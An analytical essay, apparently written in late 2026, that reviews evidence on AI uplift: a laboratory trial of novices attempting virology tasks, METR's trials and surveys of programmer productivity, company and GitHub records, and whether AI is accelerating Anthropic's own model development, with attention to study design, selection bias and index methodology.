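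The researchers also split the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who never starts a task is missing from every later step, so a single early advantage can show up in many steps. Ten people in each group reached the official halfway mark for virus production. The clearest benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

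A bigger trial could settle whether the difficulty of the endpoint hid a benefit. It would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. A longer trial might need fewer people, if more participants in both groups had time to finish.

### The same models on written tasks

The trial's models were older than those that now score 55% to 61%, but this cannot fully explain why it found little benefit, because models from the same period gave beginners a large advantage on written tasks. Zhang and colleagues had ten people without a science background answer written biology questions, alternating between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with programming experience did longer coding and design tasks, either with models or with only the internet. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude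 Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants could also use.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for beginners without them and 22.2% for experts. Across all tasks, the study reports that beginners with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times, still far more than the 1.42 times estimated for laboratory tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

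Uplift is easier to produce on a written question than in a laboratory, because the model can supply the whole written answer but can only advise on laboratory work. On most of the tests, the best model working alone beat the beginners who used models. On a molecular biology test, it scored 49.2% and the assisted beginners scored 25.3%.

Models gave no advantage on one long virology design task, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Easy access to good sources could also have reduced the models' advantage in the laboratory trial, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The virology task is weak evidence, though, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

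Studies of written attack plans are more direct tests than question sets but less direct than laboratory work. The review describes an OpenAI study of 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy, and a RAND exercise that found no significant difference in the viability of plans. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift on acquiring bioweapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. These results are consistent with a real improvement between GPT-4 and the 2025 models, but the studies used different tasks and scoring, and earlier uplift studies of this kind were often very small.

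A future laboratory trial could add an intermediate measure by having each participant write a plan before starting work. Assessors who did not know which group each plan came from would grade the plans. If the AI group wrote better plans but did not succeed more often, the obstacle would be carrying them out. If its plans were no better, the problem would be the AI's advice.

### Unskilled hands, bad advice or poor questions

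In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (SecureBio, November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans give a reason to doubt that manual skill was the beginners' only obstacle. Many readers of the trial concluded that beginners failed because written advice cannot teach that skill. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the AI group's notebooks and conversations for the cloning task. Before any manual work, participants had to choose the right materials from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

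The original analysis made manual work look like the main obstacle because it counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to complete the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. By their final attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong materials and another four were using the wrong method. Of the 29 people who could still have succeeded, 12 did, which raises the success rate at the manual stage from the 21% implied by the original coding to 41%.

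This suggests that much of the failure came from poor planning rather than poor manual skill, at least for one task. The cell culture results support the same interpretation. The researchers had expected cell culture to depend on skills that people learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed later anyway. A similar recount for the internet group, 14 of whom completed the cloning task, would show whether the models' advice was worse than what people found online.

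The models may also have been able to give more help than the beginners got from them. This would be a problem of *elicitation*, the prompting, tools or extra training used to get a model to show what it can do. The participants had only four hours of instruction, and two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image, although images can help diagnose a failed experiment. However, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, though this is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask more questions.

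Recruiting experts for the next trial would not separate these explanations. Experts have better laboratory skills, ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so a larger benefit for them could have any of these causes. A cheaper check would be to have experts rewrite the beginners' questions and put both versions to the same 2025 models. If the models answered the rewritten questions correctly and the originals wrongly, poor elicitation would explain much of the failure. If they got both wrong, the models lacked the knowledge or could not apply it. On LabBench, one-sentence prompts revealed knowledge that the models had not used, so better questions might help here too.

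### What newer models might change

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much less well. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right materials and method for the cloning task, and they had then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed it, up from 12. This is a rough upper estimate. The true number would probably be lower, because people who choose badly may also work less carefully. Better answers to recorded questions also do not guarantee more finished experiments, since a participant who gets a different answer would then do different things.

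Only repeating the laboratory trial with newer models can show how much uplift has changed. The virology test has scores from 2024 to 2026, but the trial has only one result, from the summer of 2025, so it can't contradict a later rise. Active Site plans to repeat the study, but as of November 2026 there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Acting before the next trial

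In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the trial argues that benchmarks can no longer support the conclusions developers draw from them. When models scored below experts, a low score helped to rule out danger. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, a high score does not show how much a beginner could do with a model's help. For this reason, the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. It also measured how far beginners get without AI, which no benchmark could do.

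Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The time a trial takes is a bigger obstacle than the money. METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, an older set of biology questions unrelated to LabBench. But once a written test exists, running it on the next model costs little, while another trial needs new beginners.

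SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues for acting on biology test results, which arrive sooner than trial results. SecureBio develops such tests, but it accepts that a well-run trial is stronger evidence. It argues that failing to notice a dangerous model would be much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one. A trial with a poor design or too few successes may seem to show no risk when it could not have detected one. This limitation applies to Active Site's main outcome, at least for effects as small as a doubling.

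METR and SecureBio disagree less than the discussion above suggests. METR proposes written tests for every release and trials about twice a year. It also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because the filters take months to develop. The proposal works only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot take them back if a trial six months later finds large uplift. Written tests therefore have to count for more for such a model, even though they are the weaker evidence.

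SecureBio also suggests using trials to find out which written tests predict uplift. It calls these tests "correlates of uplift", after the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill. Choosing materials for the cloning task is a plausible candidate, since this step held back nearly half of those who attempted the task and an evaluator can test each new model on the same choice in an afternoon. The next trial could check whether a better score on this test leads to more completed experiments.

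## A trial of programmers' speed that lost its comparison group

Active Site has run its laboratory trial only once, but METR has run a trial of experienced programmers twice, in early 2025 and again from August 2025, when newer models were available. The comparison depends on programmers who are willing to work without AI, and by the second trial many no longer wanted to.

### Slower with AI in early 2025

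For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined, for each task, whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

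Developers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so AI could not inflate the amount of work. They wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, so counting lines would have shown a gain. METR instead compared the time they spent on 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

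The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they expected it to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%, an error of 39 percentage points. Yet METR's data were the times that the same developers reported for each task, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with those times at about 0.6. Estimating the effect of AI is harder than timing a task, because a developer does each task either with AI or without it and never sees how long the other way would have taken.

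In screen recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and checking it. Becker and colleagues found evidence that AI slowed the developers partly because they knew their projects well and the projects were large, so the result may not apply to small or unfamiliar projects. They could not determine whether people who relied heavily on AI had been less likely to join the trial.

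### The second trial

For the trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers working in 143 code repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part before.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
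| From August 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes that AI saved time. The evidence that something changed is stronger. If these are 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the gap between +19% and −18% is about 2.3 standard errors. This gap means that the developers' speed with AI, relative to their speed without it, rose by a factor of 1.45 (1.19 ÷ 0.82), with an interval from about 1.05 to 2.0. However, the early figure covers all 16 developers, and the later one covers only the ten who came back. METR has released both datasets, so an analyst could calculate the early result for those ten alone.

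Other things had changed besides the models. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. More developers said they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Of the participants, 30% to 50% told METR they withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers had also started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a task with little supervision. Some ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

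The new developers also came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. That mix should have favoured AI, yet they saved less time than the returning developers. The difference may be due to chance, since the two groups' intervals overlap widely.

### How withheld tasks hide a benefit

An invented example shows what withholding does. A developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 50% on the other 40.

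> true mean saving = (60 × 10% + 40 × 50%) ÷ 100 = 26%

The developer can't bear to do the second kind by hand and withholds half of them from the trial.

> saving in the trial = (60 × 10% + 20 × 50%) ÷ 80 = 20%

Randomisation can't correct for the withheld tasks, because they are never randomly assigned. The trial's estimate is right for the 80 tasks that remain.

Now suppose better models raise the saving on the 40 tasks from 50% to 80%, and the developer responds by withholding 30 of them instead of 20. The true mean saving rises to 38%, but the trial's estimate is still 20%, since (60 × 10% + 10 × 80%) ÷ 70 = 20%. A repeated trial can therefore show no change despite real progress if that progress makes people less willing to work without AI.

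METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound because the missing developers are those who expect the most from AI, and the missing tasks are those on which participants expected it to help most. METR says that a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected, which limits the bias, but that it is probably missing the most active users of AI.

The argument assumes that developers know where AI helps, but in early 2025 they were wrong even about whether it helped them overall. If AI would have saved only 5% on the 20 tasks withheld in the first example, the true mean saving would be 17%, and the trial's estimate of 20% would be too high.

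METR's data allow a partial check of its argument, because developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before the coin flip. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) estimated that AI saved 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This supports METR's argument only weakly, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly for the large difference it produced and gave no measure of uncertainty. TFD also roughly calculated the effect of selection. Assuming that half of the sample was missing and resembled the tasks and developers with the largest gains, the estimated saving rose from 6% to about 20%. This shows how much selection could matter under one generous assumption, but the data don't cover the tasks that developers withheld.

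Other errors could make the estimate too high, in which case it might not be a lower bound. Developers who resent working without AI may work more slowly when they have to, which would make AI seem more helpful. They may also have lost practice, which would widen the gap even if the models had stayed the same. Some participants said that the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, so part of the time saved could come from doing a worse job. Developers who supervise an agent between other tasks may forget to count some of that time. METR judged the problems with quality and timekeeping less severe than the selection problem.

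Even if all the biases run in the direction METR expects, the estimate is still subject to chance. Its interval extends to 9% more time, so it doesn't rule out that AI slightly slowed these developers on the tasks they submitted.

### Time saved and value gained

A lower bound on time saved is also not a lower bound on the extra value a programmer produces. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives an example of a programmer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing *pull requests* (proposed changes to a program's code). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the programmer produces eight pull requests a day instead of four, and still writes four documents.

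The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, an uplift of 50%. The increase in value lies between the two, at 41% if value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. The gaps are much wider in a second example, where AI makes a task five times faster. There, the uplift is 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

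*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) derives this ordering for someone who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce as much value as possible. The ordering can fail when people misjudge where AI helps. The tasks in METR's trials probably lie between the old and new tasks, because developers chose them without knowing whether they would have AI. A 20% time saving on those tasks could correspond to a larger or smaller gain in value.

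### Self-reports and transcripts

Surveys include people who would refuse to work without AI, but respondents probably exaggerate its benefits. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, a larger group than in Anthropic's staff surveys. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question's wording.

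METR had several reasons to doubt these answers. Its own staff, who knew about the early-2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group, either because they were better calibrated or because they overcorrected. Seven respondents put their increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

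The change between the answers may be more reliable than the answers themselves. On one question about value, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, which respondents estimated from memory, and 2 times for March 2026. If respondents exaggerated both by the same proportion, the true multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.5. That is close to the 1.45 from the two trials, although the trials measured speed rather than value. But respondents gave both answers in one sitting, and people who are impressed by today's tools may remember the old ones as worse than they seemed at the time.

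METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a language model's estimates instead of the programmers' own. The model read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees working with Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time the employees spent gave savings factors between about 1.5 and 13.

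METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound because they leave out the parts of the day when people did not use AI and include work that nobody would have done by hand. In a small sample from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the time that the tasks were estimated to take without AI. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives a similar reason for calling its own estimate of this kind an upper bound. The employee with the largest factor also ran the most agents, averaging more than two main agents at once. A trial in which developers do one task at a time would miss any benefit from running several agents at once.

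### Pull requests at one company

Company records don't depend on memory or on anyone agreeing to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

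The raw increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, then subtracted the change among other developers at the company whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average increases after adoption of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

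Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the estimated gain. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which is good evidence that developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. It is weaker evidence that they accomplished more, because AI can also make code longer, as the early-2025 trial suggested. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the number per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, though that measure would miss many kinds of defect.

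He and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of better models from the effect of more practice with AI. They estimated the jump in output after each of three model releases, then repeated the calculation with an invented release in August 2025. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Each release had coincided with a steep rise in use across the company, so they could not tell from the data how much of the gain came from the models.

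### More code than finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work beyond the pull request for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting website. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of *commits* (saved batches of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by 30%.

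They also looked at four software marketplaces. New apps had become more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. These data do not include software that companies build for internal use.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, if AI multiplies the output of one stage by A and people do no extra work at the next, then:

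> output of the next stage is multiplied by (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ is how strongly the next stage's output initially responds to the previous stage's output, and ρ depends on how easily the earlier output can replace human work. Their data imply a ρ of −3, so it can replace little of that work. If θ is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. If models become much better at writing code, a count of lines may therefore rise sharply while a count of releases barely changes, because little more software reaches users.

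This makes it risky to infer productivity from the amount of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic implies that coding agents more than doubled its researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions and conclusion.

### What the measures support together

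AI probably helped experienced programmers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The two trials, the survey and the company's records all suggest this, and their main errors differ. The later trial lost people who expected large gains, the survey relied on memory, and the company counted output without measuring its value. The company's and GitHub's records share a weakness, though, because developers in both chose when to adopt AI.

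The size of the improvement is much less certain. The trial's 4% to 18% and the survey's threefold speed-up describe different tasks and different people, so the true saving for any one group need not lie between them. The GitHub results also suggest that any increase in finished software is much smaller than the increase in coding.

The measures also don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. Developers had better tools and more practice, and some had learned to run several agents at once. A programmer with those skills might get more out of the early-2025 models too.

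### Repairing the comparison

METR has proposed several ways to replace the trial. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would prevent developers from withholding any, but it would also take them away from projects they know, and that familiarity seemed to matter in early 2025. Assigning each person to use AI for all of their work or none of it would also solve some of the problems with withheld tasks. But people who won't do half of their work without AI are even less likely to do all of it that way, and differences between developers would make the result less precise. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of ordinary work and tests of agents working alone, none of which requires anyone to give up AI.

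Evaluators could also keep assigning tasks at random but rule out AI for only a fifth of them. If the tasks were equally variable, the same precision would require about 56% more tasks, or around 1,250 instead of 800. Another option is to randomise tasks between a current model and one from early 2025, if the old model is still available. Developers would probably mind this less than having no AI, and it would measure the improvement in the models directly, with the same people and tools.

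Pay could also depend on how much each developer would lose by working without AI. The median respondent to METR's survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers such answers weak evidence and suggests actually taking access away from some respondents. Paying developers the amount they had named would give the heaviest AI users more reason to take part.

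METR does not seem to have published another randomised trial of programmers since. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling among its work on the automation of software engineering and AI research. METR also wants to survey the same people again. In early 2026 the median respondent predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. Asking respondents again then would show whether they still remember AI doubling the value of their work in 2026.

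## An index of capability that bent upward at Anthropic

Programmers and researchers at Anthropic use AI to build AI, so a tool that speeds up their work could lead to the next model sooner. That model might then speed them up further, a process known as *recursive self-improvement*. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold at the point where two years of progress happen in one.

In April 2026, Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's earlier capability trend. Anthropic attributed the extra gains to causes other than AI-accelerated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Seven months later, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. The two conclusions concern different periods, so they conflict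 less than they seem to.

### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

No single benchmark can measure several years of progress. The models of 2023 would fail almost every question on a test hard enough for the models of 2026, and the newer models get almost everything right on the older tests. Psychologists had a similar problem comparing people who had taken different exams. They solved it with *item response theory*, which estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together.

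The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI publishes, applies this idea to models and whole benchmarks:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 130 should score 27%, one at 150 should score 73%, and one at 160 should score 88%.

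The method can compare models that have no benchmark in common if other models link their tests. Suppose an old model scores 27% on the invented benchmark, and a new model scores 50% on a harder one with the same steepness. A third model takes both tests and scores 73% on the easier one and 27% on the harder one. Its score on the easier test implies a capability of 150, so its score on the harder test implies that test has a difficulty of 160. The new model therefore has a capability of 160, and the old one has a capability of 130. In practice, a computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses at once.

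The units are arbitrary, since adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change any expected score. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic has its own version, which METR calls the AECI. It applies the same kind of calculation to the company's own benchmark results, including those for unreleased models. The AECI therefore uses more measurements of Anthropic's models than the public index does, but outsiders cannot rerun the calculation.

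Both indices describe each model with one number. If most of the benchmarks test programming and mathematics, a new training method that improves only those skills will raise C as if every ability had improved.

### The slope ratio

To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots the index against time and chooses a date as the breakpoint. It fits one line to the models before that date and another to the models after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. This *slope ratio* is 1 if the pace has not changed and 2 if it has doubled. For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint.

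A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. The old trend rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so the model arrived about five months ahead of the trend. If the old and new lines meet at the breakpoint and Mythos Preview alone determines the new line, then:

> slope ratio = 1 + 0.43 ÷ (years from the breakpoint to the model)

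A breakpoint six months before the model gives a ratio of 1.86, and one just under seven weeks before it gives 4.3. A proper fit uses several models, but the same five-month lead can evidently produce either end of Anthropic's range. The lead is therefore more informative than the ratio when only a few models follow the breakpoint.

Claude Opus 4.7, which came later, was only 1.0 point above the old trend, or less than a month ahead. If better research methods had been improving every new model, Opus 4.7 should have been further ahead. Its position suggests that something particular to Mythos Preview, such as its size, explained much of the jump. But Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's most capable model at the time, so its score is weak evidence of how fast the company's best models were improving.

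### Why Anthropic did not credit AI in April

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not caused the rise. One was that the researchers behind the main advances said in interviews that AI had not helped them much. People who use AI tend to overestimate how much it helps, as METR's early-2025 trial of programmers found, so researchers who say it helped little are fairly credible. However, they were explaining particular discoveries, and someone can have an idea without AI but still rely on it to write the code for the twenty experiments that test it. Anthropic did not publish the details of the advances, so nobody outside the company can check how they came about.

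The timing was also evidence against AI as the cause of the upward bend. Anthropic made the first early version of Mythos Preview available for general internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before publishing the system card. The model therefore cannot have done much of the research that produced it. But earlier models, which Anthropic's staff had been using for months, could have contributed.

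Some employees had credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions, but when Anthropic looked into these claims, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. This is a good reason to distrust early enthusiasm. However, it is one-sided evidence about the total effect, because checking only the claims of large contributions can lower the estimate but never raise it. To estimate the total effect, Anthropic would also have to look for contributions that nobody had noticed.

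The remaining argument was that productivity has only a weak effect on progress. Staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive, but research also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40 times. If the relationship has a constant elasticity, meaning that each 1% rise in productivity always raises the pace by the same percentage, then:

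> pace of progress = uplift^k

Since 40^k must equal 2, k is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19. An uplift of 4 then gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times the pace.

This supports Anthropic's claim that AI had not doubled its progress, but it does not show that AI's contribution was negligible. An increase of 0.3 would be about a third of 0.86, the smallest acceleration Anthropic reported. The actual contribution was probably smaller, because staff were comparing themselves with having no AI at all, whereas the slope ratio compares the new pace with an earlier one, when they already had some AI. If AI had already made them twice as productive, the further doubling would raise the pace by a factor of only 1.14.

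The result also depends on the assumed relationship. Suppose instead that each advance takes some staff work and some computer experiments, one after the other, and that AI shortens only the staff work. For a 40-fold uplift to double the pace, staff work must have taken about 51% of the time. The two assumptions then give:

| Uplift in staff productivity | Pace with constant elasticity | Pace if experiments take a fixed time |
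|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 12 times | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 40 times | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The columns agree at 40 because the calculation starts there. At 4, the level staff reported, one assumption gives twice as much acceleration as the other. To choose between the assumptions, Anthropic would need to know how long its researchers wait for experiments and whether AI lets them run fewer.

### Doubts about the survey and the index

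The uplift of 4 is uncertain. In a May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions, and also noted that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely.

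METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. The April argument had the same weakness, since the survey and interviews were both internal. If employees overstated their uplift, AI's contribution was smaller than 1.3, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. The bigger concern is using the survey as a warning system, because a small, badly calibrated survey could miss a real increase.

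There are also reasons to doubt the index's rise. Anthropic chose the benchmarks and may have trained Mythos Preview on similar tasks. The public ECI showed a smaller jump, which would fit a model tuned to Anthropic's own tests. But only selected partners could use the model, so the public index may have had too few results to place it accurately.

The choice of benchmarks can even determine whether a bend appears. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked for an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Three measures showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as before. A fourth, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI also found it hard to identify a single cause, because developers had increased both reinforcement learning and the computing power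 used to answer questions within the same few months.

A more basic problem is that a slope ratio treats a point as the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. In the formula for the index, steepness and distance appear only as a product, a × (C − D). An analyst could halve every distance above 150 and double the steepness of every benchmark whose difficulty and results all lie above 150. The expected scores on those benchmarks would stay the same, but a trend that had become twice as steep at 150 would now be straight. Only benchmarks that measure models on both sides of 150 can rule out this rescaling, and they are scarce where progress is fast because new models soon score near the maximum on old tests.

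A ratio of 1.9 is therefore better read as meaning that in one year the company passed milestones that would have taken 1.9 years on the old trend, not that models gained 1.9 times as much of some physical quantity. Even this reading depends on how the fit extends the old trend into a range that no earlier model had reached.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development and that this takes evidence from inside the companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published such a measure, the R&D Automation Index. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the index grades work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction under human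 oversight. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

This measures AI's role more directly than a capability index does, but it is still a proxy for acceleration. If the 26% refers to staff time, the work that Claude leads now takes no staff time, and everything else takes as long as before, then staff would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger speedup would have to come from the work in which AI only assists.

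The rise from under 1% to 26% could also have causes other than a better model. Researchers may have learned to delegate, or may have started choosing tasks Claude can do alone. If they gave Claude experiments they would never have run themselves, its share would grow even if the original work took just as long.

Claude also did most of the rating, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work by AI. The comparison between the two months fails if the rater began giving higher ratings to work of the same quality, for instance because Anthropic switched to a newer version of Claude. Having one version rate a mixed sample from both months, without the dates, would remove the effect of a version change. People could rate part of the sample to check whether the model rates work like its own too highly.

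### METR's assessment

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, amounts of code, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

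These sources let METR look at the inputs to research as well as its results. More computing power also raises a capability index, but METR could use records of training compute to check whether the company had started to increase it faster. METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

The index's main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. This range is wider than the index's because it allows for doubts about the index as well as random error. METR's staff disagreed,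 but most of those on the project accepted an estimate of about two.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, which partly agrees with Anthropic's conclusion in April. Research staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and rarely contributed on its own, though there were signs that it soon would.

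In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model put their uplift at about 12 times on average, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

An uplift of 12 gives a pace of 1.6 or 1.9 in the table above. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself. These figures are consistent, but that adds little support, because the uplift comes from the polls and the calculation starts from a rough guess that a doubling needs an uplift of 40.

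### A one-off jump or faster growth

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez describes a different reading of the scores, proposed by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

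The earlier figures give a similar answer. If Mythos Preview's five-month lead was entirely a one-off jump, it accounts for 0.43 of the 1.9 years' worth of progress in the year from October 2025, leaving 1.47 years' worth. But steady growth at 1.9 times the old rate from the start of October would also have put a model about 6 points above the old trend by early April, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was, so its score alone isn't enough to tell a sudden jump from faster growth.

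Later models can help distinguish a one-off jump from faster growth. After a one-off jump, the lead over the old trend should stay at about five months, so the slope ratio should fall from 1.86 after half a year to 1.43 after a full year. If growth is faster, the lead should keep widening. Anthropic finished training three further models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included new unreleased models.

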